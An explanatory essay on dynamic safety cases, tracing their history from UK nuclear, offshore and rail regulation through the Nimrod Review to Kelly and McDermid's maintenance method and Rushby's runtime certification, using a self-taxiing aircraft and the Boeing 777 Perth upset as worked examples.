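# Dynamic safety cases: where the idea came from, how it works and how AI safety took it up

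## What a safety case is and what makes one dynamic

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write them for aircraft, reactors, railways and weapons. In the UK, new systems in defence, nuclear power and rail need one before regulators will approve them, as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases*. A dynamic safety case, a more recent idea, links parts of the argument to data from the system in operation, with rules for what must change when the data change. Engineers need these links because a system is approved once but may operate for decades, and some of the assumptions they had to make in advance about its environment will stop being true.

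The usual definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for defence contractors. It describes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a product, service or system is safe for its application and environment. The ministry calls the safety case "through-life" and says it covers procedures and people as well as hardware. The ministry's guidance for its procurement teams, in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), distinguishes the safety case, which brings together all of a project's safety information, from the report that summarises it. "Assurance case" is the broader term for the same kind of argument about any critical property, such as security or reliability.

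Every such case has claims, evidence and an argument. Rushby (2007), in *Just-in-Time Certification*, finds these elements in all certification, whether or not anyone writes them down. The claims identify the harmful outcomes to consider and the tolerable degree of risk. The evidence consists of the results of analyses, reviews and tests. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claims.

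The ministry defines a hazard as an item, event, activity or situation that could injure people or damage property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. An icy step is a hazard, and its risk depends on how many people use it and how far they would fall. The ministry uses the term "residual risk" without defining it. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses it for the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, which is rarely zero. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the example of a nuclear plant, which cannot run without some chance of a radiological spill, so somebody has to decide how much of that risk to tolerate. In the ministry's sense, "safe" therefore means freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, rather than from all harm.

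Confidence is different from risk, though people often confuse the two. To adapt an example of Rushby's, an engineer might have 95% confidence that a reactor's protection system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. The failure rate is a property of the system, while the 95% is how strongly the engineer believes in the work that produced that figure. More testing can raise the engineer's confidence without changing how dangerous the equipment is. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) use this distinction when they define assurance as the provision of justified confidence that an item has the properties its makers claim.

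### Certification by process and by argument

Under what Rushby calls standards-based certification, the applicant follows prescribed processes and produces prescribed evidence. His main example is DO-178B, a standard for airborne software, which requires more thorough test coverage for Level A software, the most critical, than for Level B. Nobody has to write down why those tests make an aircraft safe. The claims and the argument are largely implicit, though the people who wrote the standard presumably had them in mind. In goal-based certification, the applicant writes out the claims, the evidence and the argument, and the certifying authority or a third party evaluates them.

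Rushby's paper is a manifesto for the goal-based approach, but he grants that prescribed methods can work very well where a new system closely resembles its predecessors and long experience supports the methods. Problems arise when a system is novel. He also cites a study in which static analysis, an automated inspection of program code, found significant numbers of anomalies in avionics software, with no discernible difference in rate between Level A and Level B, so the extra testing had apparently not reduced them. Rushby points out that some suppliers may use the same development process for both levels, which would weaken this evidence. Still, it is hard to say whether such a result matters when nobody has stated what a required test is supposed to establish.

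An explicit argument is useful for a dynamic safety case mainly because its assumptions are written down. If an approval rests on a written statement that ground crews keep a runway clear of snow, an inspector can check whether they do. An approval based on a completed list of tests may depend just as heavily on snow clearance, but no one would know to check. The Ministry of Defence requires its contractors to review the safety case against in-service data and look for places where operations depart from predictions or assumptions, which they can only do if someone recorded the assumptions.

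The contrast is less sharp in practice, because the ministry also expects contractors' safety cases to show compliance with relevant standards. Writing an argument out also doesn't expose assumptions that its writers never noticed. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* warns that reviewers find it harder to spot what an argument omits than to check what it contains, and that a poor diagram can make an argument look more rigorous than it is.

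### An aircraft that taxis itself

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing such arguments, developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) is the reference definition. A rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal", and a circle holds a reference to evidence, called a "solution". An oval with the letter A holds an assumption. Arrows show which elements support which, and a parallelogram, called a "strategy", can explain the step from one goal to the goals beneath it. Drawing an argument in GSN doesn't make it true.

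Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center have for some years worked with the example of an aircraft that taxis without a pilot's input. A camera on the wing films the runway. From the images a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the painted centreline and how far its heading is off, and a conventional controller does the steering. The safety objective is that the aircraft does not leave the side of the runway. A real safety case for it would be long, but a toy version needs only five elements:

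- **G1**, the top goal: the aircraft does not leave the side of the runway while taxiing.
- **G2**, a subclaim under G1: the network's estimates of position and heading are accurate enough to steer by.
- **G3**, a subclaim under G1: given such estimates, the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway.
- **A1**, an assumption attached to G2: the centreline markings are visible.
- **Sn1**, a solution under G2: in simulated taxi runs, the network's estimates stayed within the permitted error.

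G3 has no evidence yet. GSN marks such a gap with a hollow diamond, and a real case would have to supply the missing evidence. G2 and G3 together are enough to support G1, but neither is enough alone, because the system needs both good estimates and a good controller. A1 is what the standard calls an intentionally unsubstantiated statement, meaning that nobody offers evidence for it. It applies to G2 and everything beneath G2, so the author makes that part of the argument only for places where the markings are visible.

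Suppose the aircraft reaches a runway intersection where the centreline stops, one of the anomalies in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023). A1 is false there. Sn1 is still an accurate record of the runs, but the markings were visible in those runs, so the results no longer apply and G2 loses its support. G3 alone cannot support G1, so the top claim is no longer adequately supported.

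G1 may still be true, and the aircraft may well roll straight across and pick up the line on the other side, but the argument no longer gives a reason to believe that it will. Refuting a claim takes counter-evidence, the ministry's term for evidence with the potential to refute it. A log of very inaccurate position estimates at the intersection would count against G2, and tyre tracks in the grass would count against G1. The 2021 version of GSN added a dashed arrow for a challenge and a cross over any element that the challenge defeats. It also cautions that people can easily challenge the wrong element, for instance evidence that is valid but that they have misused. In the taxiing argument the cross belongs on A1. If a reviewer crossed out Sn1 instead, engineers would end up repeating tests that were already sound.

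### Static, through-life and dynamic

A static safety case looks the same the day after the aircraft crosses that intersection as it did the day before. An authority approved the finished case before the aircraft entered service, and G1 still appears to be supported. The case depends on the snapshot assumption that an argument found sound at approval stays sound in service. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases*, Ewen Denney describes a common perception of safety cases, that "you get it approved and then forget about it", and calls the criticism unfair. One respectable reason for keeping an argument fixed is the traditional view, as Denney, Menzies and Pai summarise it, that an argument that needs updating after operation was invalid from the start. An authority would also find it awkward to approve reasoning that might change the next month.

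A through-life safety case is one that people keep correct from early design to decommissioning, by whatever means. A policy clause in ASEMS's *Safety Cases* (2023) requires the Ministry of Defence's delivery teams to establish and maintain such cases. The ministry's standard for contractors gives the method, which is to collect data on usage, accidents and defects, compare them with the safety case, and agree on remedial action. For the taxiing aircraft, ground staff might report odd steering at the intersection. At the next review, the engineers would restrict the case to runways with a continuous centreline, or commission tests on runways without one, to make the argument sound again. Until then, the aircraft would have been crossing intersections that the argument did not cover. In a note in the standard, the ministry calls for immediate amendment so that the safety case stays valid for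 each build of a system, but concedes that in practice someone has to weigh the cost of updating against a less accurate argument and, possibly, a wrong estimate of risk.

A dynamic safety case is a through-life safety case that links elements of its argument to monitored data and sets rules in advance for what happens when the data change. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) calls it an "operationalization" of through-life assurance. The data can reach the case in various ways. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the ground control system that operators already use to monitor a remote vehicle.

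Denney and colleagues sketch simple rules for using colours to show confidence in parts of a safety case. They attach a condition to a piece of evidence, for example that a monitored signal has arrived for the last three time steps, or that the inputs to a neural network still resemble its training data. Depending on the data, the evidence turns green for high confidence, orange for uncertain, and red for low or no confidence. The colours then pass upwards. A parent goal is green only if all its subgoals are green, and under the strict version of the rules a single red subgoal turns the parent red.

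Suppose that engineers have developed G3, that it is green, and that a detector for unfamiliar images serves as a proxy for A1. When the detector fires at the intersection, Sn1 turns red, followed by G2 and then G1, without anyone calling a review. A permissive version of the rule turns a parent red only if none of the remaining subgoals is green, and it assigns G1 no colour when one subgoal is red and the other is green. The strict version, used above, fits this case because G1 needs both subclaims.

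The detector is fast, but it checks for unfamiliar images rather than missing paint, so it may fire at a harmless shadow and could overlook a faded line in familiar light. There is also no detector for an assumption that nobody wrote down.

Usage is often looser than these definitions. Denney calls the safety case "an active document" that people should update as they learn more about their hazards. This describes a through-life case. Feakins and colleagues call safety cases "dynamic documents" to contrast them with rigid standards, and seem to mean much the same. To tell whether a particular case is dynamic in the narrower sense, readers have to check for the links and the rules.

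### What changes, and when

The system can also change while the argument stays the same. If engineers retrain the network, the wording from G1 to Sn1 can stay as it was, but the tests cited in Sn1 were run on a network that is no longer on board. Asaadi and colleagues consider this a particular problem for systems that contain machine learning, because a component that learns or adapts in operation can invalidate a case that an authority has already accepted. A change in the surroundings can similarly undermine the case even if the aircraft stays the same, as when tyre rubber builds up over the paint.

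The argument can also change while the system stays the same. For example, restricting G1 to runways with a continuous centreline leaves the aircraft unchanged but replaces a claim that the evidence could not support with a narrower one that it may support.

In other cases, only the confidence in the argument changes. Asaadi and colleagues use the camera images and the network's estimates to compute the probability that the aircraft is within its permitted distance of the centreline, and they can recompute it as the aircraft rolls. When the probability drops, the argument stays the same, but there is less reason at that moment to believe its top claim. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), which builds on the 2015 proposal, treats this quantified confidence as central to a dynamic safety case, in addition to the structured argument.

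Confidence and the argument change at different times. Asaadi and colleagues would revise the argument only at well-defined points between missions, because an argument exists mainly to convince people. Confidence can change during a mission, provided that a machine can compute it, and a low value can trigger a countermeasure immediately. Denney and colleagues describe an inner loop during missions and an outer loop between them. The argument in a dynamic safety case therefore doesn't have to change while the aircraft is moving. When G1 turns red, the sensible response is to stop. The colour alone doesn't show what needs fixing, so the engineers work out afterwards whether to repaint the line, retrain the network or narrow the claim.

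## 1965 to 2009: Safety cases become one-time documents

UK rules required people to revise their safety cases some twenty years before anyone proposed a dynamic safety case. But many cases stopped changing once an authority had accepted them, mostly for practical reasons. Researchers later responded to these problems by trying to link safety cases to operational data.

### From reactors to railways

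In *Regulatory reform*, the safety consultancy Risktec traces the safety case to the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a UK licensing law for nuclear sites. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins trace it to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Both may be right, since engineers could have written safety cases before the Act. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) connects the idea with the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale in north-west England.

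In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens reported on workplace safety in the UK. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, credits the report with the idea that an operator should "make a case" that a system is safe to run, with evidence to support the arguments. An explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough in 1974 and a toxic release at Seveso in Italy in 1976 led to European and UK rules on major hazards. Risktec dates the wider adoption of safety cases, beyond the nuclear industry, from these rules.

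On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. In the first, he called for regulations requiring operators to submit a safety case for each installation. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put this into law. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson defends the offshore regime against the suggestion that it was a way to make life easier for industry. He says Cullen concluded that prescriptive rules alone could not have been enough.

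The railways followed in 1994. *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) lists the train crash at Clapham among the accidents behind the change, while *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* (Habli) cites rail privatisation. The Ministry of Defence wrote safety cases into its standards for contractors during the 1990s.

Early rules also required safety cases to be maintained. Kelly and McDermid quote several in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*. The nuclear regulator's principles of 1992 called for a schedule of the in-service tests and inspections on which claims in the safety case relied. Under the rail regulations of 1994, whoever had prepared a safety case had to revise it "whenever it is appropriate". The Ministry of Defence's 1997 standard for software told contractors to check any change in a system's deployment against the assumptions in its safety case, and to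 run a reporting system for incidents that might affect safety. But these rules gave little advice on how to find the parts of a case that a change had undermined, and the rail regulations left it largely to the operator to decide when a revision was appropriate.

### Why the documents stopped changing

*Safety Case Development*, a mid-1990s paper by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, described practice in the aerospace, automotive, nuclear and rail industries. It defined the purpose of a safety case as showing that a system will be acceptably safe "throughout its life". Yet companies often wrote the case after they had built the system, and treated it as a matter of presentation. By then a few key engineers carried much of the reasoning in their heads, and they never wrote down many of their assumptions. Anyone updating the document years later had to work out what those engineers had been thinking.

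That made updating expensive. Kelly and McDermid describe a safety case as a web of dependent parts, in which one change may force many others. If an authority has already certified the system, the owner may also have to submit the revised case for approval. An engineer making a small modification on a tight budget therefore has an incentive to decide that it doesn't affect the case.

Contracts also discouraged updates, because a consultant whose contract ends at delivery has no reason to amend the safety case afterwards. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls military project teams that routinely paid outside consultants to write their safety cases. Some consultants may never have visited the type of aircraft or vehicle they were writing about. He thought some of the documents were long partly to justify the invoice.

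The regulator's sign-off had a similar effect. Offshore operators needed an accepted safety case to operate, so acceptance was the natural point to finish the work. Later audits did not necessarily reopen the safety case. At the inquiry into the 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, which Cullen also led, a former railway inspector, Major Holden, said that auditors tended to chase paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate to the circumstances.

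Some of the reluctance was a matter of principle, because the traditional view was that an argument in need of updating had never been valid. That is sometimes true. If service records show that a valve has always failed ten times as often as the safety case estimated, the case was wrong when the authority accepted it. But an aircraft's safety case could have been right in 1990 and need updating because the pipes have corroded since. The traditional view also sets too high a standard for a first safety case, which, as Kelly and McDermid point out, often has to rely on predictions because the system has not yet run. They consider some updating almost inevitable even if neither the system nor the regulations change.

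It is hard to say how many safety cases became one-time documents, because the evidence comes from researchers' experience and accident inquiries, neither of which gives a count. Wilson and colleagues did not think that most safety cases of their time were flawed. In their experience, safety engineers usually produced sound safety cases, though not always obviously compelling ones, and flaws were more likely to enter during maintenance.

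### The snapshot assumption

Suppose an authority accepts a safety case because its evidence and assumptions together justify the claim that a system is acceptably safe. The snapshot assumption is that the evidence and assumptions still hold, and still justify the claim, on every later day in service until someone revises the case. Anyone who relies on an unrevised safety case makes this assumption, even if they don't state it. The assumption doesn't cover mistakes that were already in the case at approval.

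The assumption can fail in many ways. In 2009 the safety researcher Andrew Rae listed seven things a safety argument typically depends on, and Habli reproduces the list in his slides, remarking that all of them can change and often do. The table pairs each item with a way it might change, using the self-taxiing aircraft and several of Kelly and McDermid's examples.

| What the argument depends on | How it can change in service |
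|---|---|
| The specification of the design | Engineers correct a fault or replace a part that nobody makes any more. |
| The configuration and environment | The owner keeps a plant running beyond its planned life, as happened with the UK's Magnox nuclear reactors. |
| The list of hazards | The taxiing aircraft moves to an airport where vehicles cross the runway. |
| The claim that the list is sufficient | A near miss reveals a hazard that nobody had listed. |
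| The assessment of each hazard's risk | Service records show a component failing more often than the engineers estimated. |
| The claim that safeguards are effective | Train drivers hear a warning buzzer so often that they cancel it by reflex. |
| The claim that omitted safeguards were not reasonably practicable | A safeguard that was too expensive at approval becomes cheap. |

The train drivers are perhaps the most awkward case, because the buzzer works exactly as it did at approval and an inspection of the equipment would find nothing wrong. The failure is in the assumption, which possibly nobody wrote down, that a driver who hears a warning will act on it. Habli makes a similar point, that people may not follow the procedure in the safety case, by showing pages from a Boeing 757 handbook first as printed and then with the pilots' own annotations.

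The last item in the table can change even if the system, its users and its surroundings stay the same. UK law requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive, in *ALARP "at a glance"*, explains that an operator may omit a safeguard only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Spending £1 million to prevent five employees from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. The safety argument therefore depends partly on the cost of safeguards, which can fall over time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* warns that new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable. An aircraft that met the test at approval could then fail it later, even if it is no more dangerous.

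### Tracing the damage from a change

Kelly and McDermid, both at the University of York, wanted to give engineers a procedure for this. They drew on the published literature and on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, which also funded the work. Their method relies on GSN because a GSN diagram shows which claims depend on which evidence and assumptions. In the damage phase, which covers the first three steps below, engineers find out which parts of the safety case a change has undermined. In the recovery phase, they repair those parts.

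1. Engineers recognise that something has happened that might challenge the safety case, such as a new regulation, a design change or a surprising failure record.
2. They find the element of the diagram that the change affects and put a cross on it. At this stage they mark only the starting point.
3. They trace the effects. A challenge to evidence or to a claim spreads upwards to whatever it supports, and it also raises questions about the elements beneath it and the context around it. A challenge to an assumption spreads to the claim that it is attached to and to everything below that claim, because lower claims inherit the assumption.
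4. They choose a repair. They might weaken the requirement, restrict the conditions under which the claim applies, find more evidence, or change the system itself. The repair may cause damage elsewhere, so they trace its effects in the same way.
5. They repair the argument from the top down, starting with the highest damaged claim and working towards the evidence.

The tracing in step 3 is deliberately pessimistic. It marks everything the change might affect, and an engineer then decides which marks are harmless. Kelly and McDermid suggest recording the reasons for those decisions, so that a later reader can tell a considered "no impact" from an oversight. They built the method into a software tool and found such support vital for all but trivial examples, but they did not think a tool could judge the impact by itself.

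Their worked example is the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The safety case claims that the system responds in under 5 seconds. An analysis of the program code puts the worst-case response at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in timing tests was 2.4 seconds. A safeguard also detects endless loops in the program.

The challenge in step 1 is a flaw in the tool that analysed the code, discovered after the regulator has accepted the argument. In step 2, a cross marks the tool's timing results. In step 3, the doubt spreads to the claim that the analysis found the slowest path through the code, then to the figure of 2.7 seconds, and potentially to the top claim of 5 seconds. The top claim still has some support, because the timing tests did not depend on the faulty tool and their result was well within the limit.

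In step 4, the engineers could accept the loss and rely on the tests, but this would weaken the argument because tests show only the slowest response the testers happened to produce. The engineers could also postpone the repair and deal with several changes together. Kelly and McDermid judge that correcting the tool and rerunning the analysis is probably the most effective option. Before doing so, the engineers look for side effects and notice an assumption that the timings of individual program instructions are correct. The new analysis must preserve this assumption.

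Suppose the corrected tool gives 2.9 seconds. In step 5, the engineers start from the top claim, which can stay as it is because 2.9 is below 5. They change the claim of 2.7 seconds to 2.9. The claim about the slowest path keeps its wording, but the reference to the evidence must now point to the new results. The argument keeps its structure, and the margin falls from 2.3 seconds to 2.1.

If the analysis had given a result of 5.5 seconds, the engineers would have had to speed up the system or show that a slower response was still safe. The timing tests can support the top claim when the analysis is missing, but not when the analysis contradicts it.

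Kelly and McDermid draw two lessons for writing a new safety case. The first is to leave margins, which they compare to a car's crumple zone because a margin can absorb a change before it reaches the claims above. In another of their diagrams, an estimate of 1.3 in 10,000 supports a claim that the yearly probability of failure is below 1 in 1,000, so the estimate could rise more than sevenfold before the claim failed. The second lesson is to support a claim with independent kinds of evidence, like the analysis and the tests in the reactor example.

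The method has limits, some of which Kelly and McDermid acknowledge. A GSN diagram doesn't show how one piece of evidence depends on another, so engineers need a separate record of those links. The diagram also has to match the full safety case, which may run to many documents. The later steps all depend on step 1, recognising a challenge. Kelly and McDermid concede that this can be extremely difficult, and they leave it to routine monitoring and incident reports. For example, if nobody reports that drivers have stopped listening to the buzzer, engineers won't know to put a cross on the diagram.

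### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister and later a judge, led the independent inquiry. The government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, on 28 October 2009.

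The aircraft had a recent safety case. It took from April 2001 to March 2005 to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The ministry had outsourced the work to the manufacturer, BAE Systems. The Haddon-Cave review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, records that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These included H73, a catastrophic fire around the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry's project team the misleading impression that it had completed the task.

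In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave added that officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its home base, RAF Kinloss, had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave called the result a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety, meaning that people had come to treat producing a document as if it made the aircraft safe. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* compares the safety case to a paper "vault" in which people deposit risks and forget about them. Haddon-Cave's list of twelve shortcomings in military safety cases includes excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and audits that looked at process rather than substance. He also complained that safety cases for old aircraft described them as designed and ignored their age, and that the documents sat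 on shelves once written.

Others had made many of these complaints before the Review. Cullen had heard at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that rail operators relied too much on outside experts and wrote safety cases mainly to comply with the regulations. Tim Kelly, who devised the maintenance method, had warned in an earlier article against "shelf-ware", a safety case so unapproachable that its owners are happy never to open it again. In 2025, Hawkins still listed safety cases being a "paperwork exercise" among the weaknesses of current practice, and critics have since made a similar complaint about the safety documents of AI companies.

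The Nimrod safety case was already defective when BAE Systems delivered it, about eighteen months before the fire. It is often used as an example of a safety case that nobody kept up to date, but this is only partly right, because updating a bad argument might not have helped much. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the Review's conclusion that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

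The dangerous arrangement of fuel and hot pipes dated from the Nimrod's original design and later modifications. People came to accept the fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s as normal. From the late 1990s the RAF flew the Nimrods more heavily and repeatedly postponed their retirement, while maintenance became harder. Those involved in the safety case nevertheless assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They made the snapshot assumption by treating the record of a younger, less heavily used aircraft as evidence about its current safety.

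Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable. He recommended that the ministry bring them in-house, shorten them, give front-line staff a major role in writing and maintaining them, and keep one "Risk Case" for each type of aircraft throughout its life. In a statement that December, Haddon-Cave (2009, *Nimrod Review*) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The name "Risk Case" doesn't seem to have lasted, since the ministry still uses "safety case" in its ASEMS policy.

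### What one-off approval gets right

An approved safety case left unchanged is useful as a baseline. Safety can decline through many small relaxations, none of which causes visible harm, and the only way to detect this is to compare current operations with those originally approved. If engineers revise the argument whenever practice changes, the two will always match and the comparison won't reveal the decline. Kelly's article, as Haddon-Cave summarises it, describes the "apologetic safety case", in which the writers admit that something doesn't quite work as intended and then explain why that is acceptable. People who can revise a safety case at will have more chances to write such explanations, and might have written one for the leaks on the Nimrod.

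Approval at a fixed point also makes it clear who is responsible. A named official accepts a particular version of the argument, and an inquiry can later establish what that official knew. Haddon-Cave could be precise in criticising the Nimrod handover because people had signed off a finished document at a meeting. If the argument changed every week, it would be harder to tell who had accepted which version.

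A team that expects only one approval also has good reason to design conservatively, with wide margins and independent safeguards from the start, because it can't count on revising the argument later. Designers who expect steady operational data may be tempted to build closer to the limit and wait for the data. That caution makes one-time approval useful for a system that changes slowly in familiar surroundings, where the snapshot assumption may hold reasonably well for years.

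The arguments about baselines and accountability support keeping a record of each approved version, but they don't rule out revising the case. Kelly and McDermid borrow the idea of a "configuration" from engineering, meaning all the parts of a safety argument and the links between them at a given time. An authority can approve one configuration, keep it for comparison, and approve another when circumstances change. Margins are useful whether or not the case is revised, but they don't help with a hazard that nobody has listed.

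Better tools may not cure paper safety. Hawkins argues that the existing notations are good enough and that the real improvement has to come from how people use them, for instance by looking for ways a system may be unsafe. The Nimrod case supports this view, since hazard H73 was in the records and people signed off the work while it was still open. The case for better tools is stronger when nobody knows that an assumption has failed. An organisation's safety management system can catch some of these failures through inspections and incident reports, and in 2007 Rushby proposed that software monitors check some assumptions while the system runs.

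## 2007 to 2008: Moving part of certification to runtime

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International in California, proposed moving part of certification to runtime, the period when a program is running. Under this proposal, monitors gather part of the evidence that an authority would otherwise expect before approval. A monitor is a program that observes a running system and raises an alarm when a stated condition fails. In his 2007 manifesto, Rushby called the idea "just-in-time certification". In *Runtime Certification?* (Rushby, 2008), he worked out what software should monitor and how a system should respond to an alarm.

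Rushby's alarms mostly lead to action on the system, such as switching to a backup. Unlike Kelly and McDermid, he gives no procedure for revising the safety argument afterwards, so his scheme supplies only part of what a dynamic safety case needs.

### Configurations that come after approval

Certifying authorities traditionally examine a complete system whose design will not change. In 2007 the US Federal Aviation Administration certified only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and had no provision for certifying an operating system separately. But manufacturers increasingly left the final arrangement of the software to be settled late, when they integrated parts from several suppliers, when an aircraft loaded its programs, or even in flight after a fault. Rushby (2008) calls this "delayed binding" in *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, a set of slides for an aerospace conference.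 He treats adaptive software, which changes its own behaviour in operation, as the extreme case.

His main example in 2007 is the configuration data for an aircraft's shared computers. These data determine how many compartments the operating system creates, how much memory and processor time each one gets, and which ones may communicate with each other. The data could run to 50,000 lines, and one mistake might disable several functions at once. Engineers could not easily test every possible configuration in advance, and a particular aircraft might configure itself only once.

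Rushby reasoned that if a system had only one configuration, a certifier would just check that configuration against the requirements. Engineers could therefore automate the check and run it when the aircraft loads its software, so that it would have to cover only the configuration the aircraft was about to use.

The same reasoning applies to a program in operation. Suppose a minor function uses a critical resource and must follow a fixed protocol to avoid corrupting it. Engineers could either prove before deployment that the function always follows the protocol or generate a monitor that blocks any step that would violate it. Rushby suggests that runtime methods could even be more credible than the proof, because the monitor has to deal only with the next step rather than everything the function might ever do.

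Rushby also wanted components to publish models of their own behaviour and update them as their condition changed, an idea that later researchers developed into the conditional safety certificates called ConSerts. For example, a sensor could report a range instead of a single reading, and widen the range as it deteriorated. A system with 2*f* + 1 such sensors can compute a correct range even if *f* of them are faulty, so a system with three sensors can tolerate one faulty sensor. The most ambitious version would have software construct a safe controller during operation, perhaps along with a proof that anyone could check. Rushby concedes that the computation this requires is "formidable". The modest version, which he developed further in 2008, uses monitors to check the assumptions of a safety case.

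By then he had a second motive. He argued that accidents seldom happened in conditions that designers had anticipated, so researchers had turned to keeping aircraft under control in unanticipated ones, such as after major structural damage. Software that does this has to adapt, and engineers can't test it beforehand against damage that nobody has thought of. But they can specify some things that it must never do, and check in flight that it doesn't do them.

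### Assumptions as premises

To find conditions worth checking, Rushby writes the argument of an assurance case as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

S is a description of the system, R is the requirement or claim, and A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from everything to its left.

For the self-taxiing aircraft, R could be that the aircraft does not run off the side of the runway, and S could be a description of the controller and how the aircraft steers. A₁ is that the centreline markings are visible. A₂ is that the neural network's estimates stay within the permitted error when the markings are visible. The simulated taxi runs support A₂, but no evidence supports A₁, so it is an obvious candidate for checking at runtime.

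Some advocates of assurance cases preferred the model of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which an argument can carry a qualifier such as "presumably" and a list of circumstances that would cast doubt on it. Rushby objects that automated logic tools can't work with such qualifiers. A program can't check a claim that the aircraft will "presumably" stay on the runway. If the engineer instead moves the doubt into an assumption about the markings, the conclusion follows strictly from the premises, and the doubt is confined to that assumption. Engineers can then ask what evidence supports the assumption, what could make it false, and what would happen if it were. If the system can measure what the assumption refers to, they can also check it continuously with a monitor, which software tools can generate from the formal statement.

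As in the GSN version of this argument, if A₁ is false, the argument no longer supports R, but R may still be true. Rushby points out that a violated assumption may not matter to what the system is doing at the time. For example, missing markings are harmless while the aircraft is parked. He adds that a sharper analysis could have narrowed the assumption in such cases. Here, the narrower assumption would be that markings are visible whenever the aircraft is moving.

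An assumption in this form is also either true or false, so a monitor either reports a violation or reports nothing. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on machine-learning components, describes this as still typical of runtime monitoring and as a weakness, because such signals don't quantify confidence in the probability of failure.

### Assumptions, anomalies and safety properties

Monitoring assumptions can give early warning, because an assumption may fail well before anything dangerous happens. But it can be unclear whether the failure matters, so Rushby's suggested responses range from logging it and waiting for a clearer sign of trouble to starting a repair at once.

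Anomaly monitoring is for assumptions that nobody wrote down or that no sensor can check. A monitor compares the program's behaviour with a record of its normal behaviour, such as the order in which it usually passes through certain points in its code. Rushby borrowed the idea from computer security, where monitors detect a virus by the change it causes in a program's behaviour. He proposes making the record during testing. Critical software is tested very thoroughly and engineers fix the errors they find, so the record should contain little faulty behaviour. Security researchers often derive the record from the code itself, but that would be less useful here because the code already contains the mistake, and its effects would be recorded as normal.

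An anomaly here means only that the program is doing something it never did in testing. It may be an error or a harmless situation that the testers missed. If it is more likely to be harmless, Rushby recommends logging it so that engineers can see where their testing was incomplete.

Monitoring safety properties means checking directly that the system is not doing something dangerous, so an alarm is more definite and gives a better reason to attempt recovery. The difficulty is choosing the properties. The detailed requirements for each piece of software are a poor source, because the standard DO-178B is already effective at making code match them, and because every unit may meet its own requirements while the aircraft as a whole is in trouble. Rushby would take the properties from the safety claims at the top of the assurance case, which come from hazard analysis. Runtime monitoring was decades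 old by 2008, and he describes this use of the assurance case as the main novelty of his approach.

### The Boeing 777 near Perth

On 1 August 2005 a Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth, Australia, when its displays indicated that it was approaching both its maximum speed and its stalling speed at the same time. The nose pitched up, and the airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, and the crew returned to Perth and landed safely. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the event to a unit that supplied acceleration data to the flight computers.

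The unit contained six accelerometers. Number 5 had failed in June 2001 in an unusual way that still let it produce high, false readings, and the software had stopped using it. After the power went off and on again, a software error made the unit stop treating number 5 as failed. When number 6 failed in August 2005, the software excluded it and started using number 5 again.

Rushby uses the incident to show that monitors can't check every assumption. In his account, the unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart procedure allowed for only one. He argues that direct monitoring would not have been feasible because a system can't always tell that a component is faulty.

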